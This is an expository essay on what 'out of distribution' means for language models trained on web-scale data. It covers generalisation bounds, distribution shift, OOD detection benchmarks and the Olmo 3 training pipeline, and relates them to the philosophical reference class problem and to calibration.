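# What "out of distribution" can mean for models trained on internet-scale data

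## What a distribution is and how internet-scale models are trained

Machine-learning researchers call an input out of distribution when it differs from the data a model was trained on. The term matters because a test score measures how a model behaves on inputs like those in the test, and anyone who relies on the score has to know which other inputs are similar enough for it to apply. This is fairly clear for a classifier trained on one labelled set of photographs. The large language models behind chat assistants are trained on trillions of words of text, most of it from the web, then go through further stages of training, and are finally used on whatever people type. Researchers disagree about which data an input should be compared with for these models.

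A reference population is the collection of real or hypothetical cases against which someone judges whether an input is ordinary or anomalous. Given a stated reference population and a stated way of describing inputs, an input is in distribution if it is ordinary and out of distribution if it is anomalous.

### Samples, populations and what the usual assumption buys

A distribution assigns a probability, or a relative frequency, to each possible input. If 30 of every 100 emails an office receives are spam, that is one fact about the distribution of its email. A full description would give a frequency for every email that could arrive. Nobody can write that down, so practitioners estimate facts about the distribution from a sample, a finite set of cases taken from the larger population.

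Most of the theory assumes that the training data and the test data are independent draws from one distribution, so no draw influences another and the frequencies stay fixed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls test data in distribution when the joint probabilities P(X, Y) of an input X and its label Y are the same in training and in testing. This definition compares two whole distributions, so it does not specify what would make a single input anomalous.

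The assumption buys a guarantee with numbers in it. Take a classifier that someone fixed before looking at the sample. Its population error is the probability that it gets a new draw wrong, and its measured error is the share of mistakes it makes on a sample of N cases. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the link between them from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws:

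P( |measured error − population error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

With 10,000 test cases, the chance that the measured error is off by two percentage points or more is below 0.0007. This bound holds for any distribution, so we can estimate the error on a population from a modest test set even if nobody can describe that population.

A learning algorithm complicates this because it picks its classifier after seeing the data and may pick one that happens to suit the sample. One remedy is to require the guarantee to hold for every candidate classifier at once. With K candidates, a margin of ε and a permitted chance of failure of δ, the number of cases N must be at least (ln 2K + ln 1/δ) / 2ε². For a two-point margin and a one percent chance of failure, a single classifier needs about 6,600 cases and a million candidates need about 24,000. Neural networks have real-valued weights, so there is no finite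 list of candidates, and in practice developers hold some data back instead. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives two rules for this: anything goes on the training set, and models compete on the test set.

The guarantee covers an average over the distribution that produced the sample, not any particular input or any other distribution. A Princeton course text states that a model's predictions are valid only for data from the same distribution. Zhao gives a short proof that training data alone cannot extend the guarantee to other distributions. Suppose a classifier learns to read lung scans from adults only, so that children's scans have probability zero in training. Imagine two worlds where the correct diagnoses are the same for every adult but opposite for every child. Both worlds produce the same training data,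 so any learning method returns the same classifier in both, and in at least one of them that classifier is wrong about many of the children. Ruling out that world requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that the disease looks alike in children and adults.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Training and test distributions can differ in several ways, two of which have standard names. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). In symbols, P(X) changes, but P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the input, does not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs sitting in front of grass, then tested on a photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", but a classifier that relies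 on the grass may miss it.

In semantic shift, new categories appear. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox, every label it can give is wrong. Tamang and colleagues formalise this as a change in P(Y|X). *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states a narrower condition, that the training labels and the test labels do not overlap.

Applying each definition requires knowledge that is not in the data. Calling a change covariate shift requires reason to think that the labelling rule stayed the same, and Zhao considers naming a shift without checking this the most common mistake in the field. Calling it semantic shift in the narrower sense requires a list of the categories the model learned.

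### The case where the phrase works best

In image classification experiments, the dataset an image comes from can determine whether it counts as out of distribution. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 60,000 photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual split of 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Another dataset, SVHN, contains images of house numbers from Google Street View. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) trains a classifier on CIFAR-10, then tests it on 21,032 SVHN images of the same small size. The classifier has no label for digits, and every SVHN image counts as out of distribution because of its source, so nobody has to inspect the images individually.

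Researchers know the right answers in advance, so they can score a detector, a program that rates how unusual each image is. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random outside image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives a score of 50 percent, and perfect separation gives 100. *AOE* (2026) reports about 97 percent for a CIFAR-10 classifier on datasets that look very different, and about 96 percent on more similar ones. For a classifier trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a related dataset, the same method scores about 86 and 88 percent, respectively.

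A detector's score can drop much further than that when unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) tests a detector that learns without labels. It scores between 98 and 99.8 when the familiar images are faces, cars or food and the unfamiliar ones come from CIFAR-10. On what the paper calls adjacent data, where the two groups are much more similar, its score falls to 77.6 for CIFAR-10 and 68.8 for CIFAR-100.

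Whether data is out of distribution depends on the training set it is compared with. In the widely used OpenOOD benchmark, as described in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), CIFAR-100 serves as out-of-distribution data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and vice versa. The same photograph of a cat can therefore be in distribution for the first classifier and out of distribution for the second. This causes no confusion because each classifier has a single, known training set.

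### How developers make a general-purpose model

A general-purpose language model is not trained on any such single file. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account of how one is made, since they released the data and code for every stage. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or full of repetition, and pages without English text. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies, near-copies and repeated passages reduced this to 9.7 billion, under 4 percent of the original number.

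The team then sorted these pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The program that assigned the grades was trained on examples of good text that were mostly instructions, explanations and chat conversations, so a high grade probably reflects some resemblance to that kind of writing.

A filtered pool becomes a training distribution only once someone decides how often the model will see each part of it. Zhao writes the result as a weighted mixture, P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … , where each Pᵢ is the distribution of one source and each αᵢ is its weight. Ettinger and colleagues chose many of their weights by experiment. They trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, measured how well each one predicted the answers to a set of test tasks, and fitted a formula that estimates the result for any mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, subject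 to a limit on how often to repeat scarce material. Within the web pages, this gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. They also weighted text by quality. In one illustration, their scheme drops the worst 40 percent of a topic and includes the best 5 percent seven times.

| Source in Olmo 3 | Share of the cleaned pool | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
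| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Papers from arXiv | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Code is more than four times as common in the mix as in the pool, and the pool already differs greatly from the crawl. How often a document appears in training therefore depends as much on the developers' choices as on how often it appears on the web. Other teams choose differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small training run designed for outside audit, uses about 450 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), roughly 80 percent of them from the web, and weights each source by its size on disk. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens whose web portion keeps both English and Chinese pages. The corpus also includes a large amount of synthetic data, which is text generated by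 software for training.

Outsiders can rarely examine these choices. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 indicators of openness about pretraining. The average release met 8.9 of them. Only three met the indicator for disclosing the subject areas in the corpus, and none met the one for disclosing overlap between training data and test sets. The sample includes only models with publicly downloadable weights, so it excludes models that companies offer only as a service.

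In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text, predicts the next token, and is adjusted slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens this way. It then trained on a further 100 billion tokens per run, richer in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and after that on long documents.

The resulting model continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers requests. Developers first train it to imitate example answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses 871,000 of them, about 7.2 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues next train on pairs of a better and a worse answer, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for those that pass a check, such as a correct result in mathematics. At this stage, the training text is no longer a fixed file, because the developers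 choose the prompts but the model's answers change as it trains.

After training, a company that builds a product on the model usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. The product may also add earlier messages, retrieved documents and the output of software tools, and the model receives all of this as one input. Two people who ask the same question through different products therefore give the model different inputs. The inputs people give the model also change over time. Zhao points out that users adapt their prompts to the answers they get, and that later rounds of tuning change the model they are adapting to.

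Unlike with CIFAR-10, a new input to such a model can be compared with several bodies of data, and whether it counts as out of distribution depends on which one is used. A page in Welsh is ordinary in the crawl, but Olmo 3's language filter is meant to keep it out of the training mix, while a company that runs a help desk in Cardiff would expect Welsh every day. There is also no closed list of categories, so the test that marked a house number as foreign to a CIFAR-10 classifier can't be applied. Lin and colleagues conclude that for models which join images to open-ended language, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data "becomes ill-defined". Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) find truly out-of-distribution data hard to define for language models with massive pretraining, so *At the Edge of Understanding* begins with a small model they trained only on stories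 without typos, to which a misspelt word is certain to be new.

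## The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability have studied a closely related problem since the nineteenth century. Suppose an insurer wants to know the probability that a particular man will die within a year. The insurer can count deaths among men of his age, people with his illness, or residents of his town, and each count may give a different figure. The group used for the count is called a reference class. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many such groups, which give it different probabilities, and there is no obvious way to choose between them.

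### John Smith and the narrowest class

The English logician John Venn described the problem using a man called John Smith. If eight in ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, an insurer who knows only that Smith is fifty can put his chance of reaching sixty-one at eight in ten. But Smith has indefinitely many other properties, and each one places him in another class. Venn concluded that examining Smith gives no logical reason to prefer one class to another, so the choice must rest on outside considerations.

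Statistical statements can all be true and still support different predictions about the same person. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India do, and only 20 in 100 people with cancer. A thirty-year-old man living in India with cancer belongs to all three groups. Ordinary logic doesn't have this problem, because if nobody with Smith's cancer lives five years, then Smith won't either, and no other true generalisation can contradict that.

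Venn thought the problem was mild when the classes are nested. A class can be too wide. If 99 in 100 animals die within a year, that rate is a poor guide to Smith's chances. A class can also be too narrow, because an average over a handful of cases is unstable. Venn advised starting with the cases most like Smith and widening the class until the gain in numbers no longer makes up for the loss in resemblance. Familiar categories make the stopping point look natural for human deaths but not for house fires, where an insurer might reasonably count all buildings, only dwellings, or only houses with stoves.

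Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher who named the problem, proposed the rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* restates the rule as two principles. If a property has frequency u in a class, belonging to that class is a provisional reason to give an individual probability u of having the property. That reason lapses if the individual also belongs to a smaller class within the first where the frequency is different. For example, if 5 percent of dogs have fleas, we would give a neighbour's dog Flint a 5 percent chance of having them, until we learned that Flint is a dachshund and that the rate for dachshunds is different.

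### Where the rule gives no answer

Often there is no narrowest class. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people who go to live in Madeira are worse off for it, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit. Smith is English and consumptive. Neither class contains the other, so the rule can't be used to choose between them. If English consumptives are a small part of each group, both figures could be correct whether nearly all of them die in Madeira or nearly all recover. Comparing the sizes of the two classes would not help either, because they might be equally large, and the smaller one might not be the one that resembles Smith more.

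Reichenbach advised withholding judgment in such cases. Thorn finds this too cautious. If a property has frequency 0.4 in one class and 0.6 in the other, and nothing else is known, Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, inclusive. That may be a sensible degree of confidence, but it doesn't limit the frequency among individuals who belong to both classes, which can be almost anything, as the Madeira example shows.

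Some narrow classes are useless. The narrowest class that contains Flint contains only Flint, and the frequency of any property in it is either zero or one. This is certain but uninformative. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who first noticed this, proposed stating every frequency as an interval and letting a narrower class override a wider one only if its interval fails to cover the wider one's. The interval for the class of Flint alone runs from zero to one, so it covers every other interval and the class can never override a wider one.

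Kyburg also noticed that one can construct a narrow class to get a chosen result. For example, almost no member of the class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before the age of twelve reaches twelve, however healthy Flint is. Excluding this class requires a standard for which classes are relevant, and Thorn observes that earlier theories put off giving one by appealing to a notion they never explained.

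The word "reliable" is also vague, because the rule doesn't specify an acceptable margin of error. By the inequality that linked measured error to population error, 100 random cases are enough to estimate a frequency to within about 16 percentage points with 99 percent confidence, and 10,000 cases are enough to estimate it to within about 1.6. An insurer who accepts a margin of 16 points can use much narrower classes than one who requires 2, so the two may use the same records and assign the same man different probabilities.

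### The gatecrasher at the rodeo

Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) works through a standard example that L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977 and Renée Bolinger later adapted. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten pay. Alfred is the only attendee who is both a scout and a Canadian. What is the probability that he didn't pay?

| Class that contains Alfred | Members | Paid | Share who failed to pay |
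|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Scouts | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 33% |

Under Reichenbach's rule, the scouts and the Canadians are both better reference classes than the whole crowd, because both are smaller classes within it. The rule gives no way to choose between those two, since neither contains the other. Canadian scouts would be a narrower class than either, but Alfred is the only one, so there are no others to count. That leaves 10 percent and 33 percent, and the second figure depends on one person out of three.

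The counts in this version settle whether Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he paid. If eleven people had paid, this deduction would fail and the conflict would return, although the rate for the whole crowd would only change from 99 to 98.9 percent. The deduction depends on how the classes overlap, which the three percentages alone don't show. Venn's remedy for Madeira was similar. He thought the only rational course was to count English consumptives separately, where there are enough of them.

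### Whether another theory of probability avoids the problem

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every theory of probability informative enough to guide action has its own version of the reference class problem. He concluded that we can't escape the problem by giving up frequentism, the view that a probability is a relative frequency in some class.

On the classical theory, a probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, so it depends on how we divide the cases. If all we know is that a car has some colour, "red or not red" gives red a probability of one half, while "red, blue or something else" gives one third. On the logical theory, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so it varies with the evidence. A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and Smith's stay in Madeira is an instance of several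 set-ups, such as an English person in a warm climate or a consumptive in sea air.

That leaves subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, Smith may assign any probability to his death, and the reference class problem doesn't arise. Hájek objects that this is a "no-theory" theory, since it leaves unclear why anyone should rely on the number. If beliefs must also match known frequencies, we again have to decide which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this point against a proposal in medicine to treat a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief. A doctor who does so still has to decide which objective considerations should shape the belief.

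Hájek then separates the metaphysical question of what Smith's probability of dying really is from the epistemological question of which probability Smith, or his insurer, should act on.

He argues that the metaphysical question rests on a mistake. Probability relates an outcome to a condition. The probability of death given that someone is English and the probability given that someone is consumptive are different quantities, so they can differ without contradiction. There is no further, unconditional probability of death, much as there is no fact about whether Leeds is "north" until we say north of what.

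This doesn't answer Smith's own question. He knows both conditional probabilities and still has to decide whether to go to Madeira. He can't condition on everything he knows about himself, because that describes only one person and there is no mortality table for him. He must leave something out, but he can't work out what from the claim that probability is conditional. Hájek thought a general theory of the right classes was unlikely.

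Hájek supposed that a frequentist could at least give the probability of reaching sixty-one for someone described as a consumptive Englishman aged fifty. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that two insurers can agree on that description and still get different numbers, because they consult mortality tables compiled from different groups of people. A probability therefore depends on both how we describe the case and which data or model we apply to the description. These choices are separate, and the distinction matters a great deal when the case is an input to a language model.

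### Many predictions instead of one

Roth and Tolbert accept that nobody can determine one person's probability from data. They argue that the problem shrinks when a system makes predictions about thousands of people, although one might expect thousands of arbitrary choices to add up.

Their main example is a hospital that predicts which patients will return within twelve weeks. A model assigns each patient e a number f(e) between zero and one. Let F(e) be 1 if the patient does return and 0 otherwise. The hospital can't check f(e) for a single patient, because each patient either returns or does not. It can check averages. A model is consistent with a reference class S, to within a tolerance ε, if

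| average of f(e) over S − average of F(e) over S | ≤ ε

If the model's predictions for diabetic patients average 0.30 and 31 percent of them return, the model is consistent with that class to within one percentage point. A model that is consistent with every class in a list is multicalibrated with respect to that list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 and proved that such a model always exists and can be found with a modest amount of data. The amount needed grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, so a long list is feasible, but it also grows as the rarest class gets rarer.

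A single model can be consistent with many overlapping reference classes at once, which the rule of the narrowest class did not allow. But two models may both be consistent with every class on the list and still give very different predictions for many patients. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale. They solve it by treating the patients on whom the models disagree as a new reference class.

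Suppose the two models differ by more than 0.1 on at least 10 percent of patients. We can divide these patients into those for whom model A gives the higher number and those for whom model B does. One of the two groups must include at least 5 percent of all patients, which is enough to measure. Say B is higher in that group, with an average of 0.35 against A's 0.20. If 33 percent of the group return, A is wrong by 13 points and B by 2. Whatever percentage return, at least one model must fail, because the two averages are more than 0.1 apart and no result can be within 0.05 of both.

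The hospital then corrects the failed model by shifting its predictions for that group to match the observed average. If the models still disagree, the hospital repeats the step. Each round lowers the corrected model's squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, by at least an amount proportional to ε³. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert give figures for two fairly accurate models, each with a squared error of at most 0.1. Making them agree to within 5 points on 95 percent of patients, with 95 percent confidence, takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records.

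The original proof, in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023), guarantees that forecasters will agree, but they can agree on a probability that is wrong. Records of rain and dates alone would look the same whether every day had a 50 percent chance of rain or God had decided at the start of time which days would be wet, choosing half of them at random. In the second case, two forecasters could agree on 50 percent even though the true probability for each day was zero or one.

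The other reservation is that the proof does not help a man called Kasey, one of the few people for whom the reconciled models still make different predictions. Roth and colleagues reply that such people are rare enough that an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the more favourable prediction.

How rare people like Kasey are depends on an assumption in the definitions. Roth and Tolbert begin each definition by fixing a distribution over the people in question, and they assume that the records are random draws from it. Every quantity in the proof, from the share of patients on whom the models disagree to the average outcome in a group, depends on that distribution. Roth and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the sampling distribution doesn't match the underlying population, models that agree on 99 percent of the first may not agree on 99 percent of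 the second. In that case, there may be many people like Kasey.

This is a serious limit for a general-purpose model, because the method resolves disputes among classes within one population but gives no way to choose the population. Suppose two models predict whether a chat assistant's answer will be correct, and they agree about English questions but disagree widely about Welsh ones. If one question in ten thousand is in Welsh, the models count as agreeing at any ordinary tolerance, so the procedure never begins. At a help desk in Cardiff where a third of the questions are in Welsh, they disagree about a third of the time. Running the procedure again on questions from Cardiff would work, but someone would first have to decide that Cardiff was the population of interest.

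### Whether a purpose settles the choice

Höltgen holds that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, a probability is the output of a method for predicting how many events in some set will happen. The method describes a situation and turns the description into a number. Predictions are calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events in it that happen, so ten predictions of 0.3 are calibrated if three of the ten events happen. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, and we should choose one that we expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about.

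The purpose of a forecast determines which sets of cases it needs to be calibrated on. For example, suppose a person loses 1 unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, 3 by getting wet without one, and none otherwise. If the probability of rain is p, the average loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so it is worth carrying when p is above 0.25. To know how this policy will turn out overall, the person needs the forecasts to be calibrated on only two sets of days, those with a forecast above 0.25 and those with one below.

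Höltgen also explains why past calibration is evidence about the future. Suppose a method's predictions are too high or too low by 20 points on average over a whole population. Then the average error would appear smaller than 5 points in at most about 10 percent of all possible samples of 200 cases, and in at most about 0.4 percent of samples of 500. A good record on a large sample is therefore unlikely to mislead, as long as the sample is drawn without bias from the population where the predictions will be used.

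This account seems right about how to choose a reference class, but "not a problem" is too strong. The account replaces the question of which class is correct with the question of which sets matter to the person deciding, and that person may not know. Someone who carries an umbrella to work knows which days matter, but a company that releases a model to the general public has much less idea which sets of questions will matter and can hardly collect an unbiased sample of them in advance. Höltgen also grants that the reasoning is weaker for a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, because nobody can expect calibration on so small a set.

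Calibration on some sets also does not settle what a prediction means for a particular person. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises a common argument about fairness in risk scores, that if a score of 8 goes with the same rate of some outcome among Black and white people, it "means the same thing" for everyone regardless of race. Hu constructs a scoring system with this property. Among people who score 8, the rate of the outcome is 80 percent for each race and for each of two ages, but 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women.

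Emily is a twenty-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80 percent if we class her as a white person or as a twenty-year-old, 67.5 percent if we class her as a woman, and 70 percent if we class her as a twenty-year-old white woman. Calibration by race doesn't show which of these is her probability. To conclude that it is 80 percent because she is white, we would already have to know that race was the right reference class for her and for everyone else who receives a score.

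Adding more groups does not remove the difficulty. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor we can form a group of exactly the people it gets wrong. Multicalibration covers more groups and may improve accuracy, but it always leaves some out. Hu presents this as a disagreement with Roth and colleagues, although the two sides mostly answer different questions. Roth and colleagues want to limit how many people receive disputed predictions, while Hu asks what one person's score is evidence of. Roth and Tolbert agree that their method leaves Hu's question open.

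### From John Smith to an input

The usual definition of "out of distribution" compares two whole distributions, which resembles the hospital's question about all its patients. Engineers also apply the phrase to a single prompt or image, which raises a question like Smith's.

All three premises of the argument about Smith have counterparts for inputs. Like Smith, a prompt belongs to indefinitely many classes. It has a language, a length, a subject, a tone and a task, and it also belongs to the text on the web, the questions people put to chat assistants, and the messages one company receives in a week. Smith's probability of dying differs from class to class, and a prompt may likewise be common in one of these collections and rare in another. Inspecting Smith gives no ground for preferring one class, and reading a prompt doesn't show what we ought to compare it with. So an input is out of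 distribution only relative to a particular collection, just as Smith has a probability of dying only relative to a particular class.

The analogy with Smith needs adjusting because we ask a different question about an input, namely how common similar inputs are in the population. With Smith, we take his membership of a class for granted and ask how often its members have some further property, such as dying within a year. For an input, we also have to choose in what respect others must resemble it to count as similar, and this choice is easy to overlook.

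We can write the two choices into a simple measure. Let P be the reference population and let d be a way of describing inputs, such as by their language. Then

r(x; P, d) = the probability that a random case from P has the same description under d as x

An input x counts as anomalous when r is below some threshold. There are other measures of anomaly, but this one already involves both choices. For example, we can compare a customer's complaint about a late parcel, written as a poem in Welsh, with a training mix filtered for English and with the messages that reach a help desk in Cardiff. The figures are invented.

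| Reference population | Described by language: Welsh | Described by form: verse |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix filtered for English | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Messages to a help desk in Cardiff | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the complaint is out of distribution for the training mix by language but in distribution by form. For the help desk, the reverse is true. Two engineers can therefore disagree because they describe the complaint differently, even if both compare it with the training mix, or because they have different populations in mind, even if both describe it by language. Naming the population would settle only the second dispute. People who say "the model has never seen anything like this" usually name a population, at least roughly, but don't say which description they are using.

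Venn's warnings about classes that are too wide or too narrow also apply to descriptions. Every prompt is in distribution for every population of texts if it is described only as "text", and nearly every long prompt is new if it is described by its exact wording. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of twenty tokens, while a corpus of 5.5 trillion tokens contains fewer than 5.5 trillion of them. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but a newly composed sentence of that length is still unlikely to be in the corpus. Someone free to choose the description can therefore make almost any input look ordinary or novel. How researchers measure the resemblance between test questions and training data depends on which description between these extremes they pick.

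Reichenbach's rule, to use the most specific description for which we can still estimate frequencies well, helps only a little. It is sound advice once we have a population, but if we use it to choose the population, it favours whichever one has the best records. An outsider usually has better statistics for a public test set than for an undisclosed training corpus or for next year's users, but that doesn't make the test set the right population to compare an input with.

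### The special claim of the training data

A serious objection to this analogy is that a model's parameters have the values they have because of its training data, whereas no single class made John Smith what he is. The training data therefore seems to be the natural class for every input, and using any other class seems to change the subject.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the training set is a good choice of population because it explains much of what the classifier can and can't do. But it doesn't determine how to describe an input. A photograph of a dog in a raincoat is familiar if we describe it by its subject, and unusual if we describe it by the dog's clothing or the background. We can find the frequency of each description in the training set, but those frequencies don't determine which description to use. The training set is a weaker answer for a general-purpose model, which has several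 bodies of training data, because people disagree about which should count as the population.

The choice of reference class also depends on the question. To explain why a model made a mistake, it makes sense to look at its training data. To decide whether a test score applies to a new input, we need to compare the input with the population that the test cases came from. If an input is common in training but absent from the test, the score is poor evidence of the model's performance on it, even though the model may handle it well.

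### Relative does not mean arbitrary

Although the meaning of "out of distribution" depends on the choice of reference class, there can be good reasons to choose one class over another. A ship's speed similarly depends on whether we measure it against the water or the seabed. Either choice gives a definite answer, but a captain who wants to know when the ship will reach port has good reason to choose the seabed. Venn likewise denied that the choice was arbitrary in Smith's case. He thought the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace does, so the figures for consumptives are the better guide. He added that this judgment uses knowledge about disease that the two sets of figures do not contain.

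Roth and Tolbert retell an incident that shows how one way of describing the same population can be much better than another. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. One evening a white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so race was some evidence of who in the building worked there. But every attendant wore a uniform, so Franklin's clothes showed that he was a guest or a member, and the woman could see them as easily as his race.

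We can test whether a description of a model's inputs matters by checking whether the model's error rate changes with it. If a model makes mistakes on 2 percent of English questions and 30 percent of Welsh ones, language is a relevant description for that model. If its error rate is the same for questions typed in the morning and in the evening, the time of day is not relevant, however rare evening questions were in training. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed the ideal version of this test, in which a class is homogeneous when no further division would change the probability. Roth and Tolbert note that no finite amount of data can confirm that a class is homogeneous, because the condition covers every possible division. But developers can check a long list of divisions. Roth and Tolbert's definition of consistency applies directly if F(e) is 1 when the model answers question e wrongly,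 and f(e) is the predicted chance that it will. Data can therefore correct a bad choice of description, at least for descriptions that someone thinks to try and that have enough cases.

There is no similar test for the population. With the error rates above, the model fails on about 2.3 percent of questions if 1 in 100 is in Welsh, and on 16 percent if half of them are. Both figures are correct, and no further measurement of the model would show that one of them is its real error rate. Which one is relevant depends on where the model will be used. If the help desk in Cardiff knows that half its questions will be in Welsh, 16 percent is the figure it needs.

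Such a fact may also change once people act on the figures. Venn gave the example of an insurance office that charges English people a high premium for Madeira and consumptives a low one. English consumptives will soon apply as consumptives. This changes the mix of people left in the English group, so the old death rate no longer fits them, although nobody's health has changed. Similarly, if a company announces that its assistant handles Welsh well, it may receive more Welsh questions than it did when it measured the error rate.

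The choice of population is therefore least arbitrary when the use is narrow and stable, and most arbitrary when a developer releases one model for any purpose, since several populations with different error rates may then be reasonable. A speaker can still go wrong by leaving the population unstated or changing it partway through an argument. For example, a developer might call Welsh questions in distribution because the web contains many Welsh pages, then apply to them an error rate measured on an English test set. Each claim may be true of its own population, but together they don't show that the model rarely fails in Welsh.

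## Which population a model's training data represents

Much of machine-learning theory assumes that observed data is drawn from a single true data-generating distribution, a fixed assignment of probabilities to everything the world might have produced. If such a distribution existed, nobody would have to choose which population the training data represents. We would still have to decide how to describe an input, but whether it counted as anomalous would not depend on who collected the data or when.

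### Whether a true distribution exists

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that no such distribution exists for data about people. In games such as roulette, probabilities look like facts about the world because learning more about a particular spin hardly changes them. With data about people, learning more about a particular person usually does change the probabilities.

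A defender of the idea of a true distribution could define it as the actual frequencies in a whole population. Suppose we want to predict whether people in the United States will commit a crime within a year. The true distribution could be the complete record of everyone in the country over ten years, and a dataset of a few thousand people would be a sample from it. But choosing ten years rather than twenty needs a reason. The choice might hardly matter if millions of people shared each combination of attributes, but in detailed records only a few people share any given combination, and the frequency of crime among them can change a great deal with the period.

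Höltgen and Williamson measured this effect on a standard task, predicting income from US census data, in the four largest states. They trained pairs of models, one on records from 2017 and the other on the same records plus others from 2014 to 2016. Both models then made predictions for people in the 2018 data. With well-tuned models, the two predictions differed by at least 10 percent for about 10 percent of people. Predictions differed more often when the models drew finer distinctions between people.

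The two models in a pair were about equally accurate, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either training period. Some of their disagreement may come from the amount of data rather than the years, since the second model had more training records. Even so, a person whose prediction changed would find it hard to say which prediction approximated a true probability.

A second difficulty is that we often do not want a model to learn the exact frequencies in a population. Suppose that only three of millions of borrowers share a certain profile, which includes a very high income, and that two of them happened to default. The default rate for that profile is two thirds, but a sensible lender would not refuse the next such applicant on those grounds, because other people with high incomes usually repay. The lender wants a pattern that holds across similar borrowers, and a model that reproduced the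 exact frequencies would not capture it.

### Learning from a finite population

Prediction works, and that seems to need an explanation. In the nineteenth century, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed that each kind of crime recurred at a steady rate from year to year, and he explained this with an abstract "average man" who represented the nation. Höltgen and Williamson see the data-generating distribution as a more detailed version of the same idea. They show that a theory of learning can be built without assuming such a distribution, by counting the ways to divide a finite set of records.

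Take a set of l + k records, each with a yes-or-no label. Use l of them for training and leave the other k, where k is at least as large as l. For every candidate classifier, compare its error rate on the training records with its error rate on the rest. Now consider every possible way of choosing the l records. The theorem limits how many of these choices are misleading:

share of choices in which some candidate's two error rates differ by more than ε < 9 · (2l)^h / h! · exp(−ε²l / 4)

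Here h is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidates are. It is the size of the largest set of records that they can label in every possible way. The theorem also requires l to be greater than 2/ε. If h is 10 and there are 200,000 training records, fewer than 1 in 7,000 of the possible choices give any candidate error rates that differ by more than five percentage points. As k grows without limit, the theorem becomes a classical result by Vladimir Vapnik that assumes a true distribution, so dropping that assumption loses very little mathematically.

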